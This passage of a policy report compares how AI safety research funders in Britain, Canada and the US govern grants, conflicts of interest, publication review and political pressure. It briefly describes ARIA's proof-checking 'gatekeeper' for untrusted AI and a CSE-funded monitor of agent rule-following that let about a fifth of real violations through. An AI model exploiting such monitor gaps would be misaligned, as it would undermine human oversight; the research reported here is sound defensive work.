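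The team would face a different problem if it wanted to show that debate does not work. UK AISI would then be the sponsor whose method was at risk, and its scientists would read the outline, decide whether to shortlist it and hold monthly calls with the team. They might well welcome the challenge, since people who work on a method often know its weaknesses best. But the conflict-of-interest rules would have to cover attachment to an idea as well as money. Because a large share of the agenda comes from the same teams, it might also be hard to find a reviewer at the institute with no stake in the answer.

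None of the three projects in UK AISI's announcement tests a sponsor's method, but three out of sixty is too few to show whether the coalition avoids such work.

### ARIA's freedom from ordinary rules

ARIA is one of the Alignment Project's sponsors, but it runs Safeguarded AI by very different rules. Parliament created the agency through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, which allows it to favour research that will probably fail but would be very valuable if it succeeded. ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law and the usual public procurement rules. The Haldane principle, which applies to ministers' dealings with UKRI, doesn't protect ARIA's applicants.

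These exemptions save time, because ARIA can hire a start-up or a university without a long tendering process and its staff don't spend time answering requests for documents. But a rejected applicant or a journalist has no legal right to be told how a programme director reached a decision, so the public has to rely on what ARIA chooses to publish.

ARIA has published a good deal about Safeguarded AI. Every ARIA programme starts from a thesis, in which the director explains what the programme should achieve and why ARIA should fund it. Anyone who disagrees can read the argument and reply. AI Forge has published a list of challenges, but no comparable explanation of why they deserve funding.

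### A bet on mathematical proof

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, wrote the programme's original thesis in early 2024. He wanted to show that advanced AI could control important systems under mathematical guarantees of safety. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, more than twice the Alignment Project's total.

To apply the method to an electricity grid, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and then a specification, which might limit how much an AI controller can raise the chance of a blackout compared with doing nothing. An AI system would propose a way to run the grid and supply a certificate, which is evidence that the proposal meets the specification. A small program that people trust would check the certificate.

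This approach relies on certificates that can be very hard to find but easy to check. People can let an untrustworthy AI do the searching because they only need to trust the checker. Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would agree that powerful AI should act only through such a "gatekeeper".

The guarantee applies only to the model and the specification. If the engineers forgot that a storm can bring down two power lines at once, the controller could satisfy every proof and still cause a blackout. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann accepts that as proofs get longer, more depends on specifications and assumptions that people have to check. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that reveal hidden assumptions.

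ARIA originally divided the work into three technical areas:

| Area | Purpose | What ARIA did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tools | Software for writing models, specifications and proofs | Expanded it |
| 2. Machine learning | AI systems trained to use the tools | Cancelled it in 2025 |
| 3. Applications | Trials in fields such as energy and supply chains | Dropped the second phase and turned to cybersecurity |

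### How ARIA stopped an £18 million competition

ARIA (2025) planned to fund a single organisation for the second area, with a grant of £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, and a deadline of 1 October 2025. The winner had to be a non-profit with strong security and rules that kept its decisions in line with the programme's mission. Bengio, the programme's scientific director, and Dalrymple were to support the work. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

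Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought the abilities that ARIA planned to pay for would soon appear in ordinary commercial models. He pointed to measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. He recalled in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed in a single call.

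Dalrymple admitted it had not occurred to him that he could abandon the competition so late. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. Most public funders would have let the competition run, spent weeks on reviews and then either rejected everyone or, more likely, picked a winner because the money was already in the budget.

ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of the applications area, partly because powerful AI was becoming openly available, contrary to one of the programme's founding assumptions. If anyone can obtain such a system, few people will have to use it through a gatekeeper. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. By May 2026 the programme was focusing on tools to verify software and make computer systems harder to attack.

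Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, replaced him as director. She already knew the work and the teams, so the change caused little disruption. Choosing an insider also made it unlikely that the new director would doubt the programme's central idea.

### What the changes meant for funded teams

Teams building the tools fared best when the director changed. They kept the same contracts, funding and objectives, and their part of the programme grew. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for that area, so newcomers could no longer join.

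The teams that had prepared for the £18 million grant lost their chance to compete for it because ARIA no longer thought the problem worth solving, not because they had done anything wrong. ARIA had paid for their preparation, but not for the organisations they hoped to build. The competition was also open to teams without preparation money, and any that had started on a proposal had worked for nothing.

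Existing application projects could finish as planned, and ARIA considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. The others would have expected to compete for a second phase that no longer existed. Researchers who had spent a year studying drug supply chains could not easily become experts on firewalls. Ammann still lists supply chains and power grids as possible applications, but cybersecurity comes first and the programme ends in late 2027.

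All this was steering, since ARIA changed the questions because the facts had changed, and there is no sign that it wanted to bury a result. It published its reasons, including the embarrassing admission that its forecasts had been wrong. The teams also had better protection than Minerva's researchers because ARIA let existing projects run to their scheduled end.

It is less clear whether the programme lets anyone question its main idea. In 2026 ARIA asked for proposals on the question "what are the most ambitious, security-critical systems we can verify today?" It invited some teams to build verified components and others to attack them. A successful attack would be useful and publishable but awkward for ARIA, so here the programme passes a test that the Alignment Project might not. But a researcher who believes that mathematical proof will never cover the most dangerous behaviour of AI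 systems would struggle to get funding to argue this, because the people who set the programme's thesis and choose its projects are committed to the opposite view.

### Two ways to go wrong

A coalition can fail through self-censorship, without anyone making a bad decision. UK AISI's staff might leave out a question because they expect a sponsor to dislike it, and the sponsor might never know. Researchers might leave questions out of their proposals for the same reason.

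The sponsors have a strong defence. The fund had £15 million before OpenAI and the others joined, and the extra £12 million pays for research that might not otherwise happen. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Sixty teams in eight countries are much more likely to provide this variety than one director. With so many sponsors, if one dislikes a good idea, another may still pay for it. A company that wanted to suppress criticism could also do it more cheaply than by giving millions of pounds to a government fund it doesn't run.

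ARIA risks losing £59 million on one person's wrong idea. Its director can correct a mistake quickly, as Dalrymple did, but only after noticing it. Nobody outside the programme can make the director reconsider, and a director who has spent years on an idea may be the last to give it up. Fast corrections also make long projects harder to plan, since a university must hire people for two or three years based on a thesis that may change after one.

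ARIA would answer that cautious committees already control most public research money and that a country can let one agency work differently. A coalition would probably have found the original Safeguarded AI thesis too strange to fund on this scale, and it would have had trouble cancelling the machine learning grant once several sponsors had promised money for it.

The two designs also differ in how easily a researcher can tell who is to blame for a decision. When ARIA dropped its competition, applicants knew who had decided and could read his reasons within about two months. An applicant rejected by the Alignment Project doesn't know who made the decision, which could have involved UK AISI's scientists, an expert panel, a selection board and up to sixteen sponsors.

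## Canada: a spy agency's research community and a charity-run safety programme

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign communications for the Canadian government and advises it on cyber security, had the final choice of applicants in a 2023 Canadian call for AI safety research. Applicants knew this, whereas those who apply to the Alignment Project may not know who rejected them. CSE paid half the money, and the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), which funds university research for the federal government, paid the other half and ran the competition. Canada also funds AI safety research through a charity, CIFAR, which has supported subjects that CSE left out. Some professors hold grants from both programmes.

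### A partnership with one partner

The two agencies planned four calls between 2023 and 2028, each on a different topic. NSERC (2023) told applicants in a presentation that one aim was to make Canadian academics more aware of the research problems that interest CSE. In the first call, on "robust, secure, and safe" AI, NSERC offered C$700,000 or C$1.4 million a year for four years and planned to fund either one large project or two small ones. The research had to be unclassified.

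No other organisation could join as a partner. This kept AI companies out of the selection, so none could mark down a proposal to test its own product, as a company might in the Alignment Project. But it also meant that a team could not replace CSE with another partner if their relations broke down.

CSE has its own mathematicians and computer scientists at the Tutte Institute in Ottawa, who work on extracting information from large and complex datasets. David Lie, the University of Toronto computer engineer who won the first award, said CSE does not traditionally "provide a lot of funds for academic research", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Director David Lie and collaborators awarded $5.6 million for cutting-edge research*.

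### The approach that the call left out

In the call, the agencies described three approaches to safer AI. A data-centred approach improves the data a model learns from, for example by finding errors or bias. A model-centred approach builds models that work despite poor data, perhaps by detecting unfamiliar inputs or estimating their own uncertainty. The agencies called a third, people-centred approach "important", but set it aside because CSE concentrates on mathematics and statistics. They did not define this approach, but it presumably covers how people use a system's output and what happens to people when the system is wrong about them.

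CSE also favoured data-centred proposals, and said openly that this was because there was comparatively little research on data quality. That is a good reason for a funder to steer research.

Leaving out people is harder to justify when the sponsor is an intelligence agency. If a model searches a million messages, 100 of which come from real threats, and classifies 99 per cent of each kind correctly, it will catch 99 of the threats but also flag 9,999 innocent messages, so only about one flagged message in a hundred is a real threat. Better data would reduce the number of false alarms, but the harm they do depends on whether an analyst checks each one or trusts the model. How analysts respond to these flags is an obvious safety question for CSE, but a team could not make it the subject of its proposal.

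This was steering rather than capture, because CSE excluded a type of research regardless of what any project might find. The agencies did not apply the limit rigidly. Lie's project goes beyond improving data and models, and includes guidelines to help organisations comply with regulations and to support audits.

### Peer review between two decisions by CSE

Teams first sent a letter of intent of up to three pages, due on 18 October 2023. Those that CSE and NSERC invited to continue had until 31 January 2024 to submit a full application. The agencies divided the decisions as follows:

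| Stage | NSERC | CSE |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Checks that applicants are eligible | Judges whether the project meets its objectives |
| Full application | Outside experts assess merit | No listed role |
| Final choice | Draws up a list of fundable projects | Chooses from the list |
| Team members | Checks that applicants are eligible | May review and approve everyone on the team |

CSE used the same three criteria in the first and final stages of selection: how well the project fitted the topic, its likely impact on CSE's operations, and the potential for direct collaboration with CSE's researchers. The outside experts gave equal weight to the project's relevance and expected outcomes, the proposal, the team and the training of students. They could block a weak project that CSE liked but could not make CSE accept a strong one, and they never saw the projects CSE had rejected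 at the first stage. NSERC provided half the money but left the final choice to CSE, whereas NSF took part in the final choice in Minerva's joint round.

The arrangement gives CSE research it can use, and NSERC can be confident that the science is sound. The criterion about operations need not favour welcome findings, since proof that one of CSE's methods fails would also have a large impact on its work. But CSE's officials decide whether they want that kind of impact, and they can do so from a three-page outline before any independent scientist has read the full proposal.

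### The $5.6 million award

On 15 July 2024 NSERC (2024) announced a grant of $5.6 million over four years to Lie and 18 co-applicants at the University of Toronto, Concordia University, the University of Waterloo and York University. It was the only award from the first call, according to NSERC's record of funding decisions.

If the 19 researchers shared the sum equally, each would have about $74,000 a year, enough for a student or two but not for a laboratory. Most of these professors must therefore have other funding, so they do not depend on CSE.

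CSE stands to gain from the project's first goal, which is for Lie's team to find ways of training models without reliable labelled data and without depending on "external, untrusted pre-trained foundation models", according to CSE (2024). Foundation models are the large general-purpose models that most developers now build on. An intelligence agency has good reason not to trust one that somebody else has trained, because it might contain a backdoor. A hospital or a bank might have the same worry, so the research could be useful outside CSE. The other goals are to make models robust, fair and interpretable, and to write the guidelines on compliance. Lie said the work would cover the whole process of building an AI system, starting with checking whether anyone had tampered with the data.

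### Secret work as a condition of open research

The grant required teams to do some classified work. At least one applicant had to be a Canadian citizen, eligible for a TOP SECRET clearance and willing to spend two weeks or more a year on classified work at CSE in Ottawa. That person must keep the clearance for all four years. Within a year of the award, the team also had to start putting forward more citizens from among its professors, students and postdoctoral researchers, and it must continue to do so. A student who goes to Ottawa becomes a CSE employee for at least one semester. Professors and postdoctoral researchers stay on their university's payroll, and CSE reimburses their salaries. CSE reserved the right to end the grant if a team did not meet these conditions.

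It also reserved the right to review and approve every member of the community, including outside collaborators, before they started. The call lists no grounds for refusing someone. CSE needs to check the people who will enter its buildings, but most members of a large community will never go there. For those members, a short list of security grounds for refusal would protect CSE just as well and prevent it from excluding a professor for criticising surveillance.

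The clearance condition is hard to reconcile with NSERC's *Policy on Intellectual Property*, under which the council "does not support secret or classified research". The agencies therefore told applicants to describe and budget only for the unclassified part of the work. Teams must still agree to do some secret research to receive the grant, but the grant does not cover that research.

Bringing academics inside is useful because they learn which problems occur in practice and CSE gets to know people it might hire. But suppose a doctoral student designs a method for detecting corrupted data that works well on public datasets. During a semester at CSE, she tries a similar method on intelligence data and finds that it misses most of the corruption. She can publish the success but probably not the failure. Her paper would be accurate, and no official would have changed it, but other researchers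 would think the method better than it is. The agencies could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that a student may report that a method failed on "other data", without saying whose data it was or how the method failed.

### Papers, patents and yearly payments

NSERC's policy protects the open part of the work fairly well. Universities and their partners may not treat research results as confidential, and nobody may delay a student's thesis defence. NSERC claims no ownership of inventions, leaves patents and licences to the universities and the partner, and recommends that they sign a research agreement.

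CSE still has a right to review papers before publication, because universities must let partners do so. A paper should not reveal a partner's proprietary information without its permission. For CSE, that might include even the fact that it uses a certain system, so a paper on that system's faults could be very hard to clear.

The policy sets no deadline for the review. NSERC publishes sample clauses that universities can adapt but do not have to use. One gives the partner 60 days' notice and limits any delay to six months after the partner receives the draft. The university may then publish its original version, as long as it leaves out confidential information. Another gives researchers the final say over everything except the sponsor's confidential information. These clauses are good models, but six months is about twice the longest wait under SRC's 2023 contract and long enough to miss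 a major conference.

CSE also has a less visible form of influence after the award. NSERC's terms for these grants make each yearly payment depend on the partner's continued contributions, and NSERC could terminate the grant if CSE withdrew. NSERC may also stop paying if progress is unsatisfactory, if the government finds an unacceptable risk to national security, or for "other issues that may arise", a phrase that could cover almost anything. NSERC does promise to negotiate an orderly end to the project, especially for the sake of students, a commitment that would have helped Minerva's researchers in 2025.

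The prospect of renewal gives CSE less influence here than it gives the Council in AI Forge. The award lasts four years instead of one, and later calls cover other topics, so Lie's team has no obvious next round to apply for.

### What the community has published

In one result, published in November 2026 as *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues built a small model that checks whether an AI agent has followed its rules. An agent may have to obey hundreds of rules at once, from laws to a customer's instructions, and AI models become less reliable as the list grows. The checking model reads the conversation once, then tests each rule separately, so no rule affects the answer for another. Each answer is yes, no or not applicable. The model can check 1,000 rules against a long conversation in under two seconds on a single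 high-end chip.

On one standard test, the model ranked the right rule first in 97.6 per cent of the cases where an agent had broken a rule. But on real telephone calls about insurance benefits, even the best version approved about a fifth of the violations, mostly with high confidence. Pitis and colleagues concluded that the model was not yet good enough for reliable governance and should support human monitoring rather than enforce rules alone. They released their data, trained models and code.

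This is encouraging evidence about openness, because CSE helped to pay for the work and the paper plainly describes where the method fails. But the researchers invented the method themselves, and CSE loses nothing when people read about the method's failures. A paper on the weaknesses of a system that CSE already used would be a better test.

The paper also carries a notice that researchers funded through the programme do not represent CSE or the government, and CSE has the same disclaimer on its website. The disclaimer protects the agency from blame for what academics write. It may also help the academics a little, since officials have less reason to object to a paper they have already disclaimed.

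### The second community

CSE chose a different subject for its next call, which was about exploring large collections of unstructured data such as text, images, computer logs and software. In July 2025, CSE (2025) announced that Benjamin Fung of McGill University would lead the project, again with $5.6 million over four years. His team comes from ten universities, including the Royal Military College. NSERC says the next call should open in 2027.

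The work is more about helping analysts find information than about safety. CSE listed six components it wanted, from faster searching to interactive displays, and favoured proposals that combined several of them. It also asked for open-source software, so others can use the results.

NSERC changed the rules for the second call, giving CSE's interests less weight at one stage and more at two others. CSE added novelty to its criteria for letters of intent and no longer listed impact on its own operations. In the final choice, it would consider a team's "commitment to collaborate with CSE" and how well the project fitted CSE's activities. The outside experts, who in the first call had judged collaboration within the project more generally, now had to assess the steps a team had taken to work effectively with CSE. A reviewer who follows these instructions must give a lower score to an excellent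 team that prefers to work independently of CSE, so CSE's wishes now affect the one stage it does not control.

Security checks also became stricter. A federal policy of January 2024 bars grants for sensitive technology research if anyone involved works for, or receives support from, an institution on a government list of security risks. The policy came too late for Lie's competition but applied to Fung's. Applicants also had to accept that NSERC could share information with other departments for national security assessments. A new rule required prospective members to disclose any earlier partnership with CSE, which makes it easier for outsiders to notice if the agency keeps choosing people it already knows.

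### CIFAR's safety grants

The federal government launched the Canadian institute's research programme in 2024 and had CIFAR run it. The institute's other partners include the National Research Council, a federal research body, and three AI research centres (Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute), according to Amii's *AI Trust & Safety*. Projects directed by the government are separate from CIFAR's programme, so an official who needs an answer to a particular question can commission the work elsewhere and has less reason to interfere with CIFAR's choices.

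CIFAR makes at least two types of award. One type, Solution Networks, brings researchers together around a practical problem. The first two networks, in November 2025, were on AI safety in the legal system and on linguistic inequality, and each will receive $700,000 over two years, according to the University of Waterloo's *Computer science professors receive CIFAR grants for AI safety* (2025). Their combined $1.4 million is as much as Lie's community receives in a single year.

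Both subjects are close to the people-centred work that CSE set aside. A court that relies on an AI system needs to know how judges and lawyers will use it, and people whose language the system handles badly may get worse advice than English speakers. Canada's second funder has therefore funded some of what the first left out, though with much less money for these two projects.

The other type is the Catalyst grant. Pitis and colleagues had one for their work on checking rules. *Nahual* (2026), a paper about an AI model for both language and atoms, lists a Catalyst grant to one of its authors, and the project number suggests a 2026 award. The paper had many other funders, including DARPA, so it is impossible to tell how much of the work CIFAR paid for. These awards suggest that CIFAR takes a broad view of safety, but they don't show which projects it turned down.

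CIFAR's programme has its own risk of bias, towards research that reassures people about AI. Nicolas Papernot, a Toronto computer scientist, said the programme was meant to identify risks such as deepfakes, privacy breaches and discrimination, and to evaluate ways of reducing them. It also aims to increase Canadians' trust in AI, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. But people should sometimes trust a system less. If CIFAR's reviewers took that aim literally, they would prefer a study of how to reassure hospital patients about a diagnostic tool to one that might show the patients were right to worry. Aiming to help people trust AI only when it deserves trust would avoid this.

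### Who could say no?

CSE chose the subject of its own programme, excluded one approach and screened every outline. The government set CIFAR's general subject by funding AI safety, but the grants have gone to questions as different as court procedure and rule-checking software. A researcher with an unusual idea probably has a better chance of funding at CIFAR.

CSE could also reject any project on its own, even one that NSERC's experts had ranked first. At CIFAR, an official who disliked a project would have to persuade the charity to refuse it. This makes blocking a project harder but not impossible, since CIFAR relies on the government for the programme's money and would want to keep its goodwill.

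The two programmes are less separate than their rules suggest, because they draw on the same small group of academics. Papernot belongs to Lie's community, as does Sheila McIlraith, one of the researchers who worked with Pitis and thanked both CSE and CIFAR for their support. The overlap matters most for papers. Even if CIFAR asked for no review, a paper that also used CSE's money would come under NSERC's policy, and CSE would be entitled to read it first. A team that didn't want CSE to see a critical study before publication would have to fund all of it from other sources.

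## The Alan Turing Institute: a university consortium under pressure from its main funder

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, relies on government goodwill, much like CIFAR, the charity that runs Canada's government-funded AI safety grants. The institute lost that goodwill in 2025. In July the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told it to concentrate on defence and national security and made further government investment depend on the change. By April 2026 its main funder wanted it to have a single mission centred on security and defence, and its next chief executive was someone who had worked on national security in government.

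### A charity with six founders

Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) founded the institute in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which is now part of UKRI. Eight more universities, including Manchester and Bristol, joined later, but The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) still lists only the six founders as legal members. The institute is a registered charity and a company without shareholders. Its charitable purpose is to further education for the public benefit, particularly through data science research, and its trustees are responsible for its strategy.

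The Alan Turing Institute is a hub, but it also employs its own scientists and software engineers. About a quarter of its spending goes to partner institutions as grants (£14.65 million in the year to March 2025).

The original agreement between the founders allowed every board member to veto a decision, until the members replaced it in February 2024. Each founder may now nominate candidates for one seat, but the board chooses whom to appoint. Independent trustees must at least equal the founders' nominees in number, and the chair, who is independent, has the casting vote. Kedar Pandya, a senior EPSRC official, advises the board but is not a trustee. On paper, therefore, neither the universities nor the funder can dictate what the institute studies.

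### Safety and ethics work

The institute published guidance on AI ethics in 2019, and a dozen government departments put it into practice. In 2020 it helped produce widely cited guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. It is also a partner in the AI Standards Hub, and more than 400 people have contributed to the Turing Way, its online handbook for ethical and reproducible data science. These examples come from EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), an outside panel's assessment of the institute.

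The institute is a founding member of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government, companies and universities. It is also developing tests for AI systems meant to defend power grids and water plants against cyber-attacks.

A turn to defence may bring more money to researchers who look for ways to attack AI systems, because armed forces need systems that withstand attack. Researchers who ask whether a government department should use a system at all have less to offer a defence sponsor. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) had separate chapters on working with policy makers and on public engagement. The next year's report had neither, and none of its four case studies was about ethics. It described research on digital society and policy as "demand-led". Much of the demand for policy advice comes from government, which is unlikely to commission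 research into its own misuse of AI.

### A first review asks for focus and independence

Criticism of the institute began well before Kyle's letter. In 2023 EPSRC asked a panel to decide whether the institute deserved more core funding, the money that pays for rent, managers, lawyers and some research. The chair and six other members came from outside EPSRC, and two of those seven worked for the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, which is one of the institute's partners.

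The panel found strong evidence of high-quality research but could not tell from the institute's documents how it had spent its core funding. UKRI's auditors found that staff did not fill in timesheets consistently, so the institute could not show that the wages it charged to some projects matched the hours worked. Some academics told the panel that the institute competed with them for grants when it should have been bringing them together. The panel also criticised the founders' vetoes, since the five universities no longer contributed core funding. Times Higher Education reported that criticism under the headline *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024).

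The panel also criticised EPSRC for providing core funding one year at a time for a couple of years, which made it risky for the institute to start longer projects. It recommended at least £15 million a year for five years, on condition that the institute changed its governance and produced proper plans. The panel supported the institute's new strategy, which concentrated on defence and national security, the environment, and health, but did not suggest that defence should come before the other two.

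The panel also said that a national institute should be "unbeholden to either corporate or other vested interests". It was thinking mainly of the founding universities, and did not discuss what would happen if a minister put pressure on the institute.

EPSRC awarded the institute £100 million in May 2024, with annual funding rising from £18 million in 2024–25 to £22 million in 2028–29 and a review midway. The institute then assessed more than 100 research projects and decided to close, complete or spin out 78 of them. It had clearly been spreading its money thinly, since even if all £58 million it spent in 2024–25 had gone to 100 projects, each would have received only £580,000 on average.

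### The minister's letter

Kyle wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's chair, Doug Gurr, at the start of July 2025. Milmo (2025), in *Minister demands defence-led overhaul of leading AI institute*, reported that Kyle wanted the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI technology that Britain controls. Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, added that he wanted a leadership team that reflected this focus.

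Kyle wrote that the institute's "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented", according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. He also made further government investment depend on delivery of his vision, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK govs defence security and sovereignty AI* reported that he accepted the institute was independent but said it needed to focus on "delivering value for money for citizens".

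The institute agreed on 15 August to "step up" its defence work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Gurr tried to keep some room for its other work. He wrote in a letter seen by the BBC that defence should not be the institute's "sole focus", according to Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*. The annual report he signed that December still gave health and the environment as much prominence as defence.

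### Complaints, departures and a second review

Employees had meanwhile complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. According to UnHerd (2025), they alleged a "toxic internal culture" and said that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding. UnHerd suggested that the complaints came from people whose projects the institute had cut and who were at risk of redundancy. This would have given them a motive to complain, but also first-hand knowledge of how managers had made the cuts.

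Jean Innes, the chief executive, resigned on 27 August 2025. Staff then called for a total change of leadership, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). Kyle had also asked for new leaders, but for very different reasons. Innes said in Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* that her reorganisation was concluding and that it was "the right time for new leadership". Public statements do not show how far the minister, the staff or her own plans led to her departure.

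Kyle lost the technology job in that September's reshuffle, but the government kept the policy. In November a minister told the House of Lords that the letter had proposed shifting the institute's focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability, and that the reforms would build on its existing strengths, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

The results of the midterm review came out in April 2026. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praised the institute's people and found "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted:

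- a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core"
- more open decisions about priorities
- outside scientific advice and scrutiny, which the institute had evidently lost
- people from important partner organisations on the board
- a framework for judging value for money, agreed with EPSRC.

UKRI gave the institute until September to produce a plan, with an independent assessment to follow.

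The Charity Commission reminded the trustees of their legal duties, according to *Institut AI Unggulan Inggris Didesak Reformasi Strategis Usai Dinilai Kurang Efektif* (2026), an Indonesian summary of a Guardian report. In the week of the Guardian report, Gurr left to become permanent chair of Britain's competition regulator. George Williamson, the new chief executive, previously worked on national security for the government.

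The institute's standing has since improved. Some critics had earlier called for it to close, but at the end of November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* reported that a review had found "positive progress".

### What the documents support

Ministers said the institute lacked focus and gave poor value for money. The 2023 panel and the auditors support much of this criticism. The institute's managers agreed about the lack of focus when they dropped 78 projects.

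The documents give much less support to more defence work as the remedy. In 2023 the panel wanted fewer and larger projects in three fields, better accounts and a more representative board. An institute that gave health and the environment as much weight as defence could have met all of those conditions. The first published review to put defence at the core came nine months after Kyle had demanded it, and UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed unsatisfactory in review* (2026) pointed out that his department had been urging this for some time. UKRI calls the review independent, and the reviewers may well have reached that view themselves. But they were judging how well the institute matched national needs after the government had announced what those needs were. An institute that had kept its three fields would have scored badly on alignment however good its research was.

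Staff said that a minister had redirected an independent charity with a threat. That is a fair description of Kyle's letter, which tied further investment to the change he wanted, but it explains the closures less well. Computer Weekly attributed the loss of the 78 projects to Kyle's intervention, whereas the institute says it was carrying out its own strategy and the conditions that EPSRC had set after the 2023 review. The institute had a reason to play down the minister's part, but its accounts include £200,000 for staff it had given notice of compulsory redundancy before the end of March 2025, at least three months before he wrote. Some job losses therefore had nothing to do with the letter, though it may have affected how many followed and which projects survived.

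Kyle mostly wanted to steer the institute towards different subjects. His demand about the leadership is more troubling, because managers decide which findings to publicise and whom to promote. A manager whom the board appointed to please a minister may be slow to publish something that embarrasses the minister. There is no public evidence that the institute has suppressed a result. Its independence will be tested when one of its researchers finds that a military AI system is unsafe.

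### How much of the money comes from government

The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* lists government grants, which support the institute's research, separately from government contracts, under which it does work for a customer. Its figures are given below in millions of pounds.

| Year to March | Government grants | Government contracts | All other income | Government's share |
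|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19.0 | 2.9 | 15.5 | 59% |
| 2022 | 35.0 | 2.7 | 13.4 | 74% |
| 2023 | 32.1 | 5.6 | 14.7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 21.9 | 9.0 | 14.1 | 69% |
| 2025 | 24.2 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 76% |

The institute's contract income almost quintupled in the three years before Kyle's letter. Much of it probably came from the defence and security partnership, because a subsidiary that receives the institute's income from that work took in £14.4 million in 2024–25. The subsidiary made a small surplus that year, while the charity ran a deficit of £9.5 million, partly because it spent money it had received earlier. The trustees therefore had a financial reason to do more defence work even before anyone threatened them.

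EPSRC provided £20.3 million of the institute's £49 million income in 2024–25, or 41 per cent, including £17.8 million in core funding. The institute's general fund, which pays for its basic operations, received £20.9 million and spent £16.1 million. Without the core grant, the fund would have received £3.1 million, leaving a shortfall of £13 million. The institute's free reserves of £11.1 million could have covered that shortfall for about ten months.

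Losing the core grant would probably reduce the institute's other income too. The grant pays for the office, payroll and contract checks that a company expects the institute to have when it funds a research project. The 2023 panel described the institute's other funding as "contingent on" the core grant. If every part of government withdrew, the remaining £11.9 million would cover less than half of the £31.5 million the institute spends on staff.

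### How a threat can change an agenda

Kyle could put pressure on the institute without changing the terms of EPSRC's grant, because in July 2025 it was still expecting £63 million of core funding for the three years from April 2026. Suppose the trustees thought that refusing would raise the chance of losing that money by 20 percentage points. The expected loss would be £12.6 million, more than the institute's free reserves. The trustees could therefore think the government was unlikely to carry out its threat and still decide that refusing was too risky. If the core grant had been a tenth of the size, the expected loss would have been about £1.3 million, and they might have argued with Kyle.

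The midterm review made the threat more immediate, because the institute knew that reviewers would judge it well before the grant was due to end in March 2029. A doctoral student who started a four-year project in October 2025 would face that review in her first or second year and finish after the grant had ended. A manager who wants to protect her will advise her to choose a topic that the reviewers are likely to approve of. The review can therefore influence her research without anyone at EPSRC rejecting her project or changing the grant's paperwork.

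Researchers could apply to UKRI or UK AISI for grants instead, but both answer to the department that Kyle ran as minister. The Haldane principle gives them little protection, because it covers decisions on individual proposals and Kyle was writing about the future of a whole institute.

Charity law gives trustees some protection because it requires them to act in the interests of the charity and its purpose. They can still agree to a funder's wishes if they honestly conclude that the charity will achieve more with the money than without it. However, secret research fits awkwardly with a purpose of public education, because it educates very few people. Trustees who accepted classified work would have good reason to insist that the institute also publish open research on the same problems.

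Before February 2024, a trustee from any one of the five founding universities could have vetoed the turn to defence, which might have made it harder for the minister to impose. The universities still have trustees on the board, but the reform removed their veto. These trustees were the best placed to oppose the government, because a professor at Oxford or Edinburgh did not depend on the institute. If they had used the veto and the government had carried out its threat, the universities would have had to replace the core grant, at about £4 million each in 2026–27, for an institute that some academics already regarded as a competitor.

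## NSF and NIST: AI safety funding when political priorities change

Whereas the British government redirected the Turing Institute with one letter, the change of US president in January 2025 affected AI safety research through many separate decisions about grants, agreements and official names. NSF and NIST, the two agencies most involved, had both started AI safety programmes under President Biden in 2023, and some of that work continues under President Trump.

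### A donor that could watch but not vote

In February 2023 NSF asked for research on the safety of "learning-enabled systems", such as self-driving cars, in which some parts learn from data. It planned to spend $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about the risks of advanced AI, recorded a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, which is a quarter of the $20 million if that total includes the grant. The foundation Good Ventures was also a partner.

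NSF's 2023 call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, strictly limits the donors' role. NSF ran the review and made the decisions. The donors could only observe, though they could read the proposals, the panels' summaries and anonymized reviews. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. Minerva's critics had wanted an arrangement much like this. It protects applicants better than the Alignment Project does, where a contributing company may score proposals.

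The donors still had some influence because they had helped set the programme's goals and could decline to pay for another call for proposals. They also saw the rejected proposals, so an academic who wanted funding to challenge one of Open Philanthropy's favoured assumptions had to let it see the proposal.

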